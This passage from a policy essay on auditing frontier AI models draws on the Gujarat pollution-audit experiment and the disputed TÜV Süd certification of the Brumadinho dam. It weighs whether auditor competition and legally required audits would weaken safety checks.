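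The result on returning teams is harder to apply. Few people can examine a frontier model, so replacing the whole team for every engagement would often mean sending less experienced auditors, and inexperienced auditors also found fewer violations. A sensible compromise would be to add one or two new people to each returning team and have them examine the most important claims first. It is unclear whether the result for all-male teams would hold for evaluators who spend most of their time testing software.

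The study did not examine what auditors do after they discover that an old report is wrong. It does suggest that who pays for an audit and which team does it affect whether auditors find anything to correct. A duty that begins only when an auditor knows of a problem cannot make up for a failure to find it.

### The Brumadinho dam

An auditor may also notice a problem and sign anyway. That is what prosecutors and victims' families allege about a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, which belonged to the company Vale. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and 272 people died, a count that includes two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV Süd had declared it stable. (TÜV Süd is a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, which certified the PIP breast implants.)

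In Brazil, a dam's operator must give the national mining agency such a declaration twice a year or stop operating the dam, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Refusing to sign would therefore have had an immediate effect.

State prosecutors allege that the declaration was false and that TÜV Süd knew about the risks. They say internal emails from May 2018 suggest that Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. More than 1,400 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are suing TÜV Süd in Munich for over €600 million. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that their lawsuit cites messages, also from May 2018, in which employees allegedly worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of its structures.

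TÜV Süd denies responsibility. It maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that these followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that official inspectors raised no safety concerns two months before the collapse. It also argues that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse, and that the German parent company took no part in issuing the declarations.

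The Munich court heard testimony from engineers in December 2026 but has not yet ruled, and no ruling is expected before 2027, according to Último Segundo. The claimants' lawyer told reporters that expert reports clearly show that Brazilian employees had concerns and presented them to a German engineer before the decision to certify. But a Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague (Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). In Brazil, 15 people face criminal charges, including four TÜV Süd employees, and hearings are due to run until May 2027 (O Povo's *Brumadinho*, 2026). A Brazilian court has also barred TÜV Süd from issuing new reports in the country, but the ban alone does not establish what the engineers knew.

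If the allegations are true, a duty to correct published reports would have started too late, because the staff had doubts in May, several months before they signed. They first needed to be able to refuse to sign. A duty to tell the mining agency about the doubts might have helped if the employees feared breaking it more than losing Vale's business. If TÜV Süd is right that nobody knew the dam was unstable, a duty to correct would not have applied.

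Brumadinho is a single disputed case, so it cannot establish how often auditors sign against their own judgement. Similar commercial pressure is plausible in AI, where an evaluator may depend on two or three developers for nearly all of its access. Prosecutors also claim that other certifiers had earlier pointed out risks at Brumadinho. Public departure notices and handover files would help an AI regulator spot developers shopping for a more lenient auditor. The difference in pace between AI and dams matters less to this comparison, because auditors can give in to clients just as easily in either field.

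### Would competition favour speed and cost over safety?

Scholl expects that a market of AI auditors will not produce careful audits. He criticizes a proposal in which the government licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) and developers that volunteer for certification get partial protection from liability. Each auditor would have to meet the government's minimum rules, but Scholl argues that auditors would otherwise compete on speed and price. A developer that found one auditor too strict could hire another, as bond sellers did with rating agencies before 2008.

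He does not think customers would prevent this. People who buy a building usually want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down, but some AI customers might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

The evidence from Gujarat supports Scholl on price. Competition there pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work, and plants could get the result they wanted. However, Duflo and colleagues mention separate research in which Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat higher prices. Scholl also notes that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, Enron's accountants, after Enron collapsed. Still, concern for reputation did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat, and Andersen's clients left only after the harm had occurred.

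For now, Scholl's prediction does not describe frontier AI auditing very well. METR and some other evaluators do not depend on developers' fees, and they seem to worry more about losing access than about a cheaper rival. That could change if a law made audits compulsory and commercial firms entered the market. Developers would then need reports by a deadline, and an auditor that promised one in two weeks would have an advantage over one that needed two months. Frequent model releases would increase this advantage.

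Scholl also objects that randomly assigned auditors have less reason to invent better safety tests, which supporters of the proposal hope competition will encourage. The experiment in Gujarat does not test this objection, because auditors there measured pollution with standard methods. AI auditing badly needs better methods. A government could fund research on new tests separately and assign auditors at random only to check specific claims, such as whether a filing accurately reports an evaluator's results, because those checks need little innovation.

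### Would a legal duty produce minimal compliance?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recently concluded in guidelines for policymakers that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes inside a company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, fears that companies will test models mainly to reassure the public, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

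The ordinary audits in Gujarat looked much as O'Shaughnessy would predict. The law required them, but about three in ten plants in the study filed none in a given year. Some of these had closed or disputed that they had to file. The regulator distrusted the reports and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry asked the courts to abolish the requirement because the regulator was not following up on the audits.

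However, the reformed audits were just as compulsory, and they were much more accurate. This suggests that compulsory audits need not be empty if someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor and somebody checks the work. The plants' response fits O'Shaughnessy's view better. They reduced pollution mainly where they risked severe penalties, and the number that met the legal limits barely rose.

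Trust is probably more important in AI auditing than it was in Gujarat. A pollution auditor can sample a waste pipe even if the plant's managers dislike the visit, but an AI auditor depends on help from the developer's staff. Because there are only a few developers, a large part of the market would be affected if one company cooperated less. The auditor would also have little time to find the missing information before the next model appeared.

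Minimal compliance may undermine a duty to correct less than it undermines a general duty to undergo an audit. In the invented case, the developer could comply grudgingly by adding only the 70% result to its filing, and the agency would still have the number it needed. The harm might come at the next audit, if the developer's staff had learned to say less to the evaluator.
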